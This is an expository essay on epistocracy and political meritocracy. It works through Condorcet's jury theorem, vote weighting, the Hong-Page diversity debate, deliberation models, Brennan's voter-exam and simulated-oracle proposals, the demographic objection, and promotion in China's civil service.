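The top row shows the theorem in reverse, which *Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective* (2009) calls its "dark side". When 101 voters are each right 45% of the time, their majority is right only about 16% of the time, so they would do better to let one of them decide. Raising each voter's accuracy from 45% to 55% would raise the majority's to about 84%.

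Condorcet's jury theorem rests on strong assumptions. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions that voters are equally competent, that each is more likely to be right than wrong, that they judge independently, that there are exactly two options, and that everyone votes. According to *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025), the classical version also requires that voters have common interests and vote for what they sincerely believe. Real voters may instead vote for their own interests, and a majority that judges those interests perfectly can still make a decision that is bad for everyone else.

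Some critics deny that political questions have correct answers. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems*, a question often seems to lack a correct answer because it is ambiguous. In a presidential election, for instance, it is unclear whether voters should pick the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. But someone who argues that voters are too ignorant to choose well cannot consistently deny that correct answers exist, because that argument assumes that some choices are better than others.

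### Ignorance and shared error

A majority can choose correctly even when most voters are uninformed. If 100 of 1,001 voters are well informed and right 80% of the time, while the other 901 guess at random between two options, the guesses split almost evenly. The informed voters therefore usually decide the result, and the majority is right about 97% of the time. Economists and political scientists call this the miracle of aggregation.

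If the 901 are instead right 45% of the time, because a popular misconception pulls them slightly the wrong way, they cast on average about 90 more wrong votes than right ones. That is more than the informed voters' average surplus of 60 right votes, so the majority is right only about 17% of the time. The two groups cancel out when the 901 are right just under 47% of the time, so even a slight shared bias among ignorant voters can outweigh a well-informed tenth of the electorate.

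Political ignorance is often biased in this way. In polls by the health-policy organisation KFF during the 2010s, Americans guessed on average that foreign aid took more than a quarter of the federal budget, when the true share was about 1%. Random guesses would normally err in both directions, but with a share that small, almost all wrong guesses are too high. A vote on whether cutting foreign aid could balance the budget would probably give the wrong answer however many people took part.

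*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) finds that, before considering any evidence about the voters, the theorem is very unlikely to hold for a large electorate unless the more competent have more votes. But people who can see whether prices are rising or a war is being lost may well do better than chance on many questions, and worse on others.

Besides leaning the wrong way on average, voters can be right or wrong together. Their votes are not independent, even though a secret ballot stops them from copying each other in the polling booth. *Jury Theorems* explains that voters see the same evidence, speak the same language and learn the same ways of thinking, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead others.

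In one model the entry mentions, voters sometimes copy a single opinion leader. Suppose that a commentator and every voter in a country of millions are each right 55% of the time, and that each voter has a 10% chance of copying the commentator. When the commentator is wrong, only 90% × 55% = 49.5% of the votes are correct, so the majority is wrong too. The majority is therefore right only 55% of the time, no more often than the commentator alone, whereas it would almost never be wrong if nobody copied.

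Competition between opinion leaders helps majorities judge much better. Suppose each voter has a 10% chance of copying each of two commentators who err independently. When the commentators disagree, their followers' votes cancel out and the other voters decide. The majority then goes wrong only when both commentators do, about 20% of the time. Rival parties and newspapers can protect an electorate in the same way if they do not make the same mistakes.

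*Jury Theorems* also describes a version of the theorem that allows for misleading evidence. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time on 80% of questions, but only 40% of the time on the other 20%, where the evidence is misleading. A single voter is then right 56% of the time overall. A majority vote among 101 such voters is right about 79% of the time, but no crowd can do better than 80%, because large crowds get nearly all the misleading questions wrong. *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises* describes a similar result, in which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

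This modest version of Condorcet's case for democracy is the most defensible one. It assumes that misleading questions are less common than fair ones, which a critic of voters may deny. It also assumes that everyone is equally competent. If some people are much better judges than others, a few of the better judges might outperform the whole electorate.

### How much each vote should count

An expert who is right 90% of the time can gain or lose accuracy by deciding by majority vote with two colleagues. If each colleague is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, and the expert would do better alone. If each colleague is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time, even though both colleagues are less accurate than the expert. Two equally accurate colleagues improve on the expert's judgment only if each is right more than 75% of the time.

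This threshold comes from a general rule for weighting votes. Suppose options A and B are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and voters err independently. A voter who is right with probability *p* is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to choose A if A is correct as if B is, so their vote for A multiplies the odds in favour of A by that ratio. A vote for B divides the odds by the same ratio. The ratio is 9 for a voter who is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for one who is right 60% of the time.

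The best decision is to choose A if the final odds are above 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so that each side's votes can simply be added up, with each voter having a weight of

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The side with the larger total weight should win. With natural logarithms, an expert who is right with probability 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and a voter who is right with probability 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. The expert outweighs five such voters, whose combined weight is 2.03, but not six. If the expert and the five others vote as equals and toss a coin to break ties, the group is right about 77% of the time. If they follow the expert, it is right 90% of the time.

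A voter who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and one who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so their vote is best counted for the other side. In the example of the 1,001 voters, the rule would ignore the 901 if they guess and reverse their votes if they are right 45% of the time. If only the 100 informed voters took part, their majority would almost never be wrong.

The formula explains the appeal of giving competent people more votes, as some of the schemes in the next section do, but it requires information that nobody has. An examiner can check a forecaster's record against what happened, but most political choices have no agreed right answer to check a voter's record against. Small errors in estimating a voter's accuracy also change the weights a lot when that accuracy is near 100%. A voter who is right 99% of the time should have more than twice the weight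 of one who is right 90% of the time, while a voter who is right 80% of the time should have less than two-thirds the weight of the 90% voter.

The formula also assumes that experts err independently. If all 100 informed voters learned from the same textbook and are wrong whenever it is wrong, together they deserve the weight of a single voter who is right 80% of the time. Competence tests do not detect this, because 100 people who make the same mistakes can all score very well.

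### The dispute over diversity and ability

If able people think alike, a more varied group might do better than a group of the best. Hong and Page (2004) tested this idea with a computer simulation in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They placed 2,000 possible solutions around a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a search rule with three step lengths. A solver with the rule (1, 4, 11) looks one place ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same four and eleven places ahead, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when no solver can improve on the solution.

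When steps could be up to 12 places long, the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.6 as a group, while ten solvers chosen at random reached 94.5. With steps of up to 20, the figures were 93.5 and 96.1. The best solvers had similar rules and so tended to get stuck in the same places. But random selection sacrificed very little ability, because the solvers differed much less in ability than surgeons and randomly chosen citizens do at surgery. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3.

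Hong and Page also proved that, if the numbers are large enough, a random group of problem solvers will outperform a group of the same size made up of the best individuals from a larger random draw. Their theorem assumes that no solver can always find the best solution, that some solver can improve on any solution short of the best, and that there is a single best solver. It also assumes that the pool contains as many copies of each solver as the draws require.

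Landemore built a case for democracy on this result, and Romaniega (2023) quotes her argument at length in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. She argues that nobody can predict which problems a country will face, so nobody can know in advance whose way of thinking it will need. Including everyone on equal terms brings in the most ways of thinking, and she holds that this variety matters more to a group than its members' individual competence. She has said the theorem shows that a random group of people who think differently is better than "a bunch of Einsteins", and she also uses it to argue for randomly selected assemblies.

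In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem does not show this. She first gave a counterexample in which two solutions have the same value. One solver moves from the first to the second and another moves back, so neither is stuck but nobody makes progress. The theorem is true if no two solutions have equal value, but Thompson considers it trivial even then.

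To explain why, she imagines six solvers, each matched to a face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. Ten thousand rolls will almost certainly include at least fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are all the same solver. In Hong and Page's model, fifty copies do no better than one, and by assumption one solver alone does not always find the best solution. The theorem therefore compares everybody, including the best solver, with the best solver alone. Real employers cannot hire copies of one person, and if they could, the copies could divide up the work.

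Thompson also reproduced the simulation, which does not depend on clones. But the groups she assembled to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median random group. If diversity explained why the random groups succeeded, the most diverse groups should have done best.

Romaniega extends her criticism and proves a rival theorem, in which a more able group beats a more diverse one once the diverse group includes some solvers who can make things worse. However, one of his own examples suggests that Hong and Page had a point. It has four possible solutions, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, and three solvers:

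| Starting value | Solver 1 reaches | Solver 2 reaches | Solver 3 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | ½ | ¼ | ½ |
| ½ | ½ | ¾ | ½ |
| ¾ | 1 | ¾ | ¾ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Solver 1 is the best individual, averaging 0.75, while each of the others averages 0.69. But solvers 2 and 3 together reach at least ¾ from every starting point and average 0.81, contrary to Romaniega's claim that a group without solver 1 cannot outperform it. Two weaker solvers can therefore beat the best one, or any number of copies of it, if each can continue where the other gets stuck.

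Such examples show that diversity can beat ability, but not how often it does. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication of Hong and Page's models and concludes that they provide no reliable evidence of whether or when this happens. Experiments with people have had mixed results. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, Krause and colleagues confirmed the prediction when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem. This may be because guesses about marbles err in both directions, while a statistical puzzle can lead most people to the same wrong answer.

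Hong and Page also assume that all solvers value solutions in the same way and recognise an improvement when they see one, so an extra solver never makes the result worse. In politics, citizens often disagree about whether a proposal is an improvement, and a persuasive speaker can lead a meeting from a good plan to a bad one. Landemore's point about unpredictable problems is still a good reason to include people with different experience, but it does not show that varied experience matters more than competence.

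### When discussion helps

In Condorcet's model, voters do not need to talk to each other, and discussion can even do harm by making their errors less independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, argue that this is misleading because real voters start with different and overlapping pieces of evidence. An ordinary vote overcounts widely known evidence, gives well-informed and poorly informed people the same weight, and misses conclusions that require facts held by different people.

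Suppose three councillors have to decide whether a bridge is safe, with positive numbers for evidence that it is and negative numbers for evidence that it isn't. The first councillor has seen a reassuring report worth +1. The second has seen the same report and a slightly worrying photograph worth −0.5. The third has seen an engineer's warning worth −2. Two of the three vote that the bridge is safe, although all the evidence adds up to −1.5, counting the shared report once. If they share everything before voting, all three will vote that it is unsafe.

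Dietrich and Spiekermann model discussion as sharing and absorbing. Each person has some chance of sharing each piece of evidence they hold, and each listener has some chance of taking it in. Every piece of evidence points the right way on average, but random noise can make it misleading. The best possible decision, based on all the evidence, is right with a probability of

F(√*S*/σ),

where *S* is the number of pieces of evidence, σ measures the noise, and F is the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 2, one piece of evidence gives the right answer 69% of the time, five pieces 87% and twenty pieces 99%. No amount of discussion or number of voters can beat this limit, because if the evidence as a whole is misleading, everyone who weighs it properly will be misled.

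Discussion makes the limit much easier to reach. Without it, Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem guarantees that a growing group will approach the limit if each voter has more than an 87% chance of holding each of five pieces of evidence, since more than half the voters are then likely to hold all five. With discussion, each voter could start with only a 20% chance of holding each piece, as long as they have an 85% chance of absorbing it once somebody shares it. That gives them a 20% + 80% × 85% = 88% chance of ending up with it, just above the threshold. Some people must also keep sharing what they know as the group grows.

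But discussion can make a group's decision worse. Suppose instead that the three councillors hold separate pieces of evidence worth +1, +1 and −1.5. The total is +0.5, and two of the three correctly vote that the bridge is safe. If only the third councillor speaks and the others listen, the other two each end up at −0.5, and all three vote the wrong way. Nobody has lied or reasoned badly, but the third councillor's evidence has counted in all three votes, while the other evidence has counted only in the votes of the councillors who held it.

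Dietrich and Spiekermann ran simulations, most with nine people and five pieces of evidence, and found four situations in which discussion does harm. In the first, everyone starts with entirely separate evidence, so a simple vote already works well. In the second, people share very little but absorb almost everything they hear. In the other two, some pieces of evidence are much easier to share, or much easier to absorb, than others. In all four, discussion does harm by making a few pieces of evidence too influential. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore recommend discussion in which everyone contributes substantially and no kind of evidence has an advantage. They do not insist that everyone speak equally, since some people may have more to contribute.

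*You All Need to Hear This* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a different theorem, about jurors who discuss a case before voting. A few rounds of discussion can be enough for a large group to judge well, but simulations show that the benefit depends on how the jurors acquire their evidence, and therefore on how varied that evidence is at the start.

A jury or a small assembly can follow Dietrich and Spiekermann's advice by asking every member to speak, but a national electorate cannot. Most voters listen to a few broadcasters, party leaders and popular accounts and share little beyond their friends, which resembles the harmful case where people absorb much but share little. Vivid stories also spread more easily than statistics. An electorate can therefore do worse than a small group drawn from the same citizens, even though Condorcet's theorem favours the larger group.

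## Giving the competent more voting power

If some citizens judge politics much better than others, a state could give them more of the vote. Some philosophers have proposed taking the vote away from people who fail a test, while others would let everyone vote and then change how the votes count. Most of these proposals require the state to assess millions of voters, which is a much larger task than screening a few hundred candidates for office.

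### Exams and extra votes

The simplest scheme is restricted suffrage, under which citizens take an exam and only those who pass may vote. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, lists the exams that Brennan has suggested. A state could use the US citizenship test or questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. It could also require a pass in the American secondary-school Advanced Placement exams in economics and political science. These exams differ greatly in difficulty, so the choice of exam would determine how many people could vote. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent rule, a claim that a later section examines.

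Plural voting gives everyone a vote but gives some people more than one. Mill set out a possible scale in 1859, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces:

| Occupation | Votes |
|---|---|
| Unskilled labourers | 1 |
| Skilled labourers | 2 |
| Foremen and superintendents | 3 |
| Farmers, manufacturers and traders | 3–4 |
| Lawyers, doctors, clergymen, artists and other professionals | 5–6 |
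| University graduates and members of learned societies | At least as many as professionals |

Mill did not explain why a foreman should have three votes rather than two. By the weighting rule in the previous section, six votes to one is the correct ratio if professionals are right 92% of the time and labourers 60%, or if the figures are 62% and 52%. Mill could only guess at such figures from people's jobs.

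Extra votes can also make someone else's vote worthless. If three people have two votes each and a fourth has one, any two of the first three can outvote everyone else, so the fourth person can never change the result.

The philosopher Thomas Mulligan wants to estimate voting weights statistically from how people voted in the past. This may sound impossible without a list of correct answers, but the rate at which voters agree can reveal how accurate they are. Suppose that voters 1 and 2 err independently and are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

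*a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂),

which rearranges to 2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1). A third voter adds two more equations of this kind and only one more unknown, which makes it possible to solve for each voter's accuracy:

(2*p*₁ − 1)² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2*a*₂₃ − 1).

If voters 1 and 2 agree 66% of the time, voters 1 and 3 agree 58% of the time, and voters 2 and 3 agree 54% of the time, then voter 1 is right 90% of the time, assuming that all three do better than chance.

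These estimates are badly wrong when voters make the same mistakes. Suppose all three are right 60% of the time, but voters 1 and 2 always vote alike because they follow the same party. Voter 3, who votes independently, agrees with each of them 52% of the time. The formula then gives the two party followers an accuracy of 100% and voter 3 an accuracy of 52%, so party loyalty looks like good judgement. The state would also have to link each person's votes across elections, which is hard to reconcile with a secret ballot.

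### Calculating what informed citizens would want

Brennan seems to prefer a scheme he calls government by simulated oracle. Everyone votes, gives details such as their income, race and sex, and takes a test of basic political knowledge. The government then estimates how the same population would have voted if everyone had known the answers, and adopts that result instead of the actual vote.

Suppose a town votes on a bus subsidy. Half its citizens are rich and half are poor, and the rich are more likely to pass the test.

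| Group | Share of citizens | Support for the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, passed the test | 30% | 30% |
| Rich, failed the test | 20% | 40% |
| Poor, passed the test | 10% | 80% |
| Poor, failed the test | 40% | 60% |

In an ordinary vote, the subsidy fails with 49%. If only those who passed the test could vote, it would get 42.5%, because three-quarters of them are rich. The simulated oracle instead counts every rich citizen as voting like the informed rich and every poor citizen as voting like the informed poor. Support is then 30% among the rich half of the town and 80% among the poor half, so the subsidy passes with 55%.

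Brennan (2020), in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy*, notes that political scientists already use this method to study how knowledge affects opinions. He would have the government publish the raw data so that newspapers and researchers could check its calculations. But someone would still have to decide which influences on a vote are biases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of evangelical Protestants, who are much more opposed to abortion than followers of other religions. It is unclear whether a government should correct for their religion or respect it as the source of a sincere conviction.

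### A veto council and a lottery for the vote

Brennan has also proposed a council of citizens who have passed a demanding competence test. An elected legislature would still make the laws. The council could strike them down, but could not pass laws, issue decrees or appoint anyone. The economist Bryan Caplan similarly suggested letting the US president's Council of Economic Advisers veto laws it considers uneconomical.

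People can vote more selfishly on a small council because each vote is more likely to decide the result. Kogelmann cites an experiment in which some people voted selfishly when they were likely to decide the result, but morally when their chance was one in eleven. On a council of eleven whose members are equally likely to vote either way, each member has about a one in four chance of casting the deciding vote. The council would need nearly 80 members to bring that chance down to one in eleven.

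In López-Guerra's enfranchisement lottery, the state draws a random sample of citizens before each election, and only they may vote. They first attend an intensive programme about the options on the ballot, but they don't have to pass a test. Brennan's version adds an exam at the end of the programme, and those who fail it cannot vote.

The lottery produces a much smaller electorate, which can be less accurate by Condorcet's theorem. Ten million independent voters who are each right 50.1% of the time will almost never choose wrongly, while 1,001 such voters will do hardly better than a coin toss. But if training raises their accuracy to 55%, the 1,001 will almost never choose wrongly either, so the small size matters little. A greater danger is that a biased programme could mislead everyone in the sample at once.

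### The demographic objection

Estlund's demographic objection to Mill's plural voting is that educated people may share traits that damage their judgement enough to cancel the benefits of education. Race, class and gender affect who gets an education, and he thought they bias everyone somewhat, including people of good will. Giving extra votes to a demographically balanced sample of graduates might not help, because educated people could still share some other harmful trait.

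The people who passed a competence test would differ demographically from everyone else. According to *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy*, white Americans score higher on tests of political knowledge than black and Hispanic Americans, and men score higher than women. Brennan himself expects that those who passed a voter exam in the United States today would be disproportionately white, well-off, educated and male. Some critics consider this unfair whatever its results, but the demographic objection is that such an electorate might not choose better.

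In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens show why giving informed people more voting power might not improve decisions. Knowledge can make each person more likely to vote correctly even though informed people as a group vote no better than uninformed people. They compare this with statins, which reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because people take them when their risk is already high.

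Suppose an uninformed voter without strong party loyalties is right 60% of the time. Knowledge adds 10 percentage points to anyone's accuracy, and strong partisanship subtracts 25. If 80% of informed voters and 30% of uninformed voters are strong partisans, informed voters are right 50% of the time on average and uninformed voters 52.5%. More knowledge would make any voter more accurate, but an exam that excluded the uninformed would lower the average accuracy of those who vote.

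Ingham and Wiens separate two mechanisms that could produce this result. One is unequal opportunity to learn. Suppose that a country's racial majority is more likely to go to university and therefore to pass an exam in economics. Party A is the better choice at the next election, and Party B has a history of encouraging racial division. Members of the majority might support Party B out of prejudice, but the exam could do harm even if nobody who passed it was prejudiced. Minority citizens might distrust Party B because of its history, or might have unionised jobs and support Party A for its union links. Either reason would make them more likely to vote correctly than those who passed, and neither depends on knowledge.

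The other mechanism is unequal motivation, which would remain even if everyone had the same opportunities. Almost anyone can look up the candidates' positions, but a single vote so rarely matters that few people bother. Those who do may be partisans who enjoy reading that they are right or want facts to use in arguments. A test of such facts would then unintentionally select partisans. Apathetic citizens might be more willing to change their minds, but they have little reason to inform themselves.

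Brennan replies that people mostly vote for what they think is good for the country, so an electorate of privileged people would not simply favour itself. This does not answer Ingham and Wiens, since neither mechanism depends on selfish voting. Kogelmann also doubts the evidence behind the reply. Several of the studies Brennan cites find that self-interest explains little about political opinions, but some of these also find that party loyalty and racial prejudice explain a lot.

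### Why statistical correction may fail

Brennan's other reply is that the simulated oracle can correct for demographic differences, but it can do so only for traits the government has measured. In the bus subsidy example, suppose the poor citizens who passed the test are mostly activists for the party that proposed the subsidy. They would have supported it however little they knew, and learning more would not change the minds of other poor citizens. Support among the poor would then stay at 64% even if everyone were informed. If the figures for the rich are accurate, a fully informed town would reject the subsidy, with 47% in favour, but the oracle would approve it with 55%.

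The government could ask about party membership and correct for that too. But Ingham and Wiens suggest many other traits that could affect both knowledge and votes, including ambition, personality and a taste for argument. Social scientists have come to doubt that anyone can measure all such traits. People would also have a reason to lie about them once their answers affected the result.

López-Guerra's lottery avoids this problem, because the people it selects differ from other citizens only by chance and in the training they receive. This works only if nearly everyone selected takes part, so the state would have to compel them or pay them well. Brennan's exam at the end brings the problem back, since partisans may study harder for it.

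Brennan compares political competence to skill at flying. According to Brookings' *Rise of the libertarian technocrats*, he says he is justified in believing Qantas pilots have better judgement about piloting than he does. But licences are easier to defend for pilots than for voters, because examiners can check whether licensed pilots crash less often, and a pilot's class or party loyalty has no obvious effect on how well they land a plane. Ingham and Wiens make a similar point about engineers choosing between two designs for a bridge. The traits that accompany engineering knowledge probably do not affect the choice, and if an engineer has a conflict of interest, the others can exclude them.

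Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, wants expert institutions to rule only within their own fields. She argues that fields such as medicine and climate science have their own standards for recognising experts, which outsiders generally trust, but that politics has no such standards because nobody can check a political expert's record without first assuming some view of what good policy is.

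Ingham and Wiens go too far in concluding that there is no reason to take restricted suffrage seriously as a practical proposal. If knowledge helps, and the traits that accompany it are as likely to help as to harm, informed voters should on average do somewhat better. The statin example is different because doctors know that patients who take the drug start with a higher risk. To make the same argument about voters, critics need evidence that informed people have worse judgement in some other respect.

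### Whether informed voters are more partisan

The philosopher Michael Hannon argues that such evidence exists. People who know the most about politics tend to be the most partisan, and partisans are especially likely to reason towards the conclusions they want. The political psychologists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found that people who knew more about politics looked for arguments that supported their views and spent more effort attacking those that didn't. Hannon also cites research in which less informed voters responded more to the state of the economy when deciding whether to keep a president.

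Gibbons (2022), in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, replies that these studies provide little evidence about genuine experts. Taber and Lodge asked 17 general questions about politics and compared the top half of their participants with the bottom half. An Italian study asked only three questions, two of them about who held particular offices. People who do well on such tests might pass an easy voter exam but fail the exam for a veto council. Some evidence suggests that the very best informed resist partisan influence better than others, though Gibbons concedes that nobody has shown that people who could pass a much harder exam are less biased.

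Gibbons also denies that uninformed voters are fair-minded. Taber and Lodge found that these voters' views were just as extreme, and thought they showed less bias because they lacked the motivation and ability to defend their opinions. Voters don't always respond sensibly to the economy either, since they often reward a president for recent growth and ignore the years before it.

This reply weakens Hannon's conclusion but does not justify a mass exam. If partisans learn more about politics because they are partisan, a test of knowledge will still select them. Gibbons accepts this and suggests testing for rationality as well, for example by asking people to state the best case for a view they oppose. He admits that testing a whole electorate this way would probably cost too much, and that cheaper tests of reasoning might even favour the more partisan. He thinks the idea is more practical for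 a veto council, whose few members could take long and varied tests. However, ambitious candidates could practise sounding fair-minded, just as they could learn to report an ordinary set of dice rolls.

### Whether the objection also applies to democracy

In practice, democracy does not give every group equal influence. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy*, Brennan points out that advantaged people vote more often than others, even where voting is compulsory. He gives a rough ranking of eight systems, from those that give the advantaged the least extra influence to those that give them the most. The simulated oracle and the enfranchisement lottery come first, followed by democracy with compulsory voting and then democracy with voluntary voting. The veto council, plural voting and restricted suffrage all rank below democracy, so his argument helps only some of the schemes.

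Kogelmann reports that 70.9% of eligible white Americans voted in 2020, compared with 58.4% of other eligible Americans. He still thinks being unable to vote is worse than not voting, because politicians have to worry that a group with low turnout will vote in large numbers if they treat it badly enough. They have no such worry about people who have lost the right to vote.

Gibbons (2025) argues more generally, in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, that any reform that shifts power to a new group may also increase the influence of traits that lead the group to choose badly. For example, some philosophers want to give young people more voting power because they will live with the long-term effects of today's policies. But their immaturity might cancel the benefit of their greater stake in the future. Likewise, someone who lived in an epistocracy would have no reason to expect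 better decisions from giving everyone the vote. Estlund accepts that the demographic objection does not show that equal voting produces better decisions, as do Ingham and Wiens.

A defender of democracy can answer that democracies tend to be richer than other states and to protect liberties better. Gibbons replies that this record cannot show whether a particular reform would work. The same reasoning counts against replacing equal voting with an untested scheme, so it favours whatever system a country already has, which for most of Brennan's readers is democracy.

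Mistakes are also harder to correct after restricting the vote than after extending it, because people who lose the vote cannot use it to demand it back. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* describes how this could keep an unequal system in place. Voters who benefit from unequal schooling can stay in power without doing anything wicked, just by leaving the schools as they are. After the abolition of slavery in the United States, one legislator opposed an educational test for voters because states could respond by failing to educate freed people.

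### Who would write the test

Anyone writing a competence test must first decide what competence is. Kogelmann argues that a competent voter reasons well, follows current events, knows some social science, knows which policies are morally permissible, and is motivated to vote accordingly. An exam can measure most of these at least roughly, but not the motivation to vote morally, because people who lack it can lie. This motivation is close to good faith, so a voter exam has the same weakness as an exam for officials.

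A state might instead look for behaviour that usually accompanies good motives, such as volunteering. Kogelmann expects this to work only at first. Once volunteering earns people the vote, those who want political influence will volunteer whatever their motives, and volunteering will become a weaker and weaker sign of good ones. Many people may be willing to do this even for a single vote, since many already spend time and money supporting a party or a football team without expecting to affect the result.

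An exam that measured only knowledge and reasoning could still be useful. Kogelmann accepts this but says nobody knows whether the resulting electorate would make fewer unjust decisions. Excluding ignorant voters removes one source of injustice but could make another more common if those who pass are less moral than those who fail.

Brennan wants to limit the exam to basic facts and social science that few experts dispute. Gibbons (2022) points out in *On Epistocracy’s Epistemic Problem* that an easier exam would also let more people vote. But an easy exam may still exclude people who could vote sensibly by following a party or interest group they understand. Brennan also argues that a voter who wants a stronger economy cannot choose between a free trader and a protectionist without knowing which policy would help. If a harder exam included that question, whoever marked it would almost be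 telling people how to vote.

Kogelmann imagines that an expert agency would write the exam, and he sets aside the question of what would keep the agency honest. American history gives reason to worry about this. Southern states used literacy tests to stop black citizens from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the tests, and local officials had wide discretion over who passed. *The promise and peril of epistocracy* (2019) suggests that epistocracy's biggest flaw may be that we don't know enough to make it work well.

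### What the schemes could achieve, and what countries have tried

Condorcet's theorem shows that a large electorate magnifies small differences in accuracy, so an exam that raised voters' average accuracy from just below 50% to just above it could transform a country's decisions. An exam that did the opposite could do as much damage. The real effect would probably be smaller in either direction, because voters share many of their mistakes. Nobody knows whether an exam would raise or lower accuracy, since measuring the change requires agreement on which votes were correct.

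Some countries have tried cruder versions of plural voting. Between the 1890s and the First World War, Belgium gave men up to three votes each, with extra votes for being educated, owning property or heading a family. Britain let many graduates vote both at home and for a university seat until a 1948 law abolished the practice. Gibbons mentions Britain, New Zealand and Ireland in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, but he thinks it is unclear what their experience shows, because their rules differed from those that philosophers propose today. Property is a measure of wealth, and a degree is only a rough measure of political knowledge.

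Countries also give power to experts outside elections. Gibbons cites the economist Garett Jones's evidence that independent central banks produce lower inflation and steadier growth than banks under closer political control. But he admits this evidence offers little support for voter exams or veto councils. A central bank has a narrow task, and people can compare inflation with the bank's target, while voters have to judge almost everything a government does.

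No national election has used the simulated oracle, the enfranchisement lottery or vote weights estimated from voting history. The lottery would be the easiest to test. A city could train a random sample of citizens before a referendum, ask them to vote separately and publish their result beside the official one, without taking anyone's vote away. This would show how much training changes people's votes, though not whether their votes improve.

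## Filling offices by examination and promotion

A voter exam tests each person only once, but a state that fills offices by examination and promotion can watch officials at work for decades before giving any of them great power. China chooses its leaders in roughly this way, though connections count too. Several philosophers inspired by Confucius think leaders chosen by an improved version of this system could govern better than elected politicians.

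### How officials would rise

Candidates would take a competitive exam, and those with the best marks would get junior posts. Some would go on to run a small area such as a township. Their superiors would compare their results and promote the most successful to a county, then a city, a province and finally the national government. Age or term limits would make officials retire, which would free posts for the people below them and stop anyone from ruling for life.

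Repeated promotion could screen candidates very effectively. Suppose, as before, that 10% of candidates are worthy and that each promotion passes 80% of the worthy and 20% of the unworthy. Four promotions in a row would then let through 41% of the worthy but only 0.16% of the unworthy, so about 97% of those who reached the top would be worthy. But this assumes that errors at each promotion are independent, which is unlikely if superiors at every level enjoy the same flattery.

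### The versions of Bell, Bai and Chan

Daniel Bell, a Canadian political theorist who has spent much of his career in China, is the model's best-known defender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his formula from *The China Model* (2015): "democracy at the bottom, experimentation in the middle, and meritocracy at the top". Citizens elect local leaders, whom they may know personally. Mid-level governments try out policies before the whole country adopts them. National leaders rise by examination and promotion. Bell has suggested that peers contribute 60% of an official's assessment for promotion, and superiors and subordinates 20% each.

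The philosopher Tongdong Bai and the political theorist Joseph Chan both propose a national parliament in which citizens elect the lower house and members of the stronger upper house are chosen on merit, as Ziliotti explains in *The Moral Basis of Political Meritocracy* (2017). Chan would fill the upper house with experienced public servants, selected by other members of the elite. Bai accepts human rights and the rule of law, but wants government "for the people, of the people, but not by the people".

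Defenders expect leaders chosen for merit to plan further ahead. Bell argues that elected politicians neglect people who cannot vote for them, such as future generations and foreigners. Officials chosen for merit might therefore do better on long-term problems such as climate change. However, officials who want promotion also need results quickly. Chinese provincial leaders usually stay in one post for only a few years, so a policy that takes twenty years to work will not help them rise.

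The other promised benefit is less polarisation. Parties need loyal supporters to win elections, and those supporters often come to dislike the other side. Bell and Chan think this antagonism harms citizens' characters and the quality of government. Officials competing for promotion need to impress only their assessors, but they still have rivals, and the public sees less of the fighting. Su and Tao's *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (2024) describes how China's leaders since Mao Zedong have built factions and used them against each other.

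### Whether growth or connections earn promotion in China

Researchers have tested the Chinese system mostly by studying the leaders of the country's 31 provinces. Each province has a Communist Party secretary and a lower-ranking governor. Many national leaders have held one of these posts, and a province's economic growth is a visible measure of its leaders' results.

Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, found that between 1979 and 1995 China's provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted, and less likely to lose their jobs, if they had better economic results. Their paper became one of the most cited pieces of evidence that Chinese officials compete for promotion by raising economic growth. But Su and Tao report that Tao and other colleagues could not reproduce the result after correcting errors in the data.

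*Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu 2012) studied members of the Central Committee, a body of several hundred senior Party figures. It estimated their ranks from incomplete official information and found no evidence that fast economic growth led to higher rank at any party congress of the reform era. Factional ties to top leaders, education and success in collecting provincial revenue all helped. Education and revenue collection are signs of competence, but an official who is good at raising revenue may be more useful to the government than to the citizens who pay.

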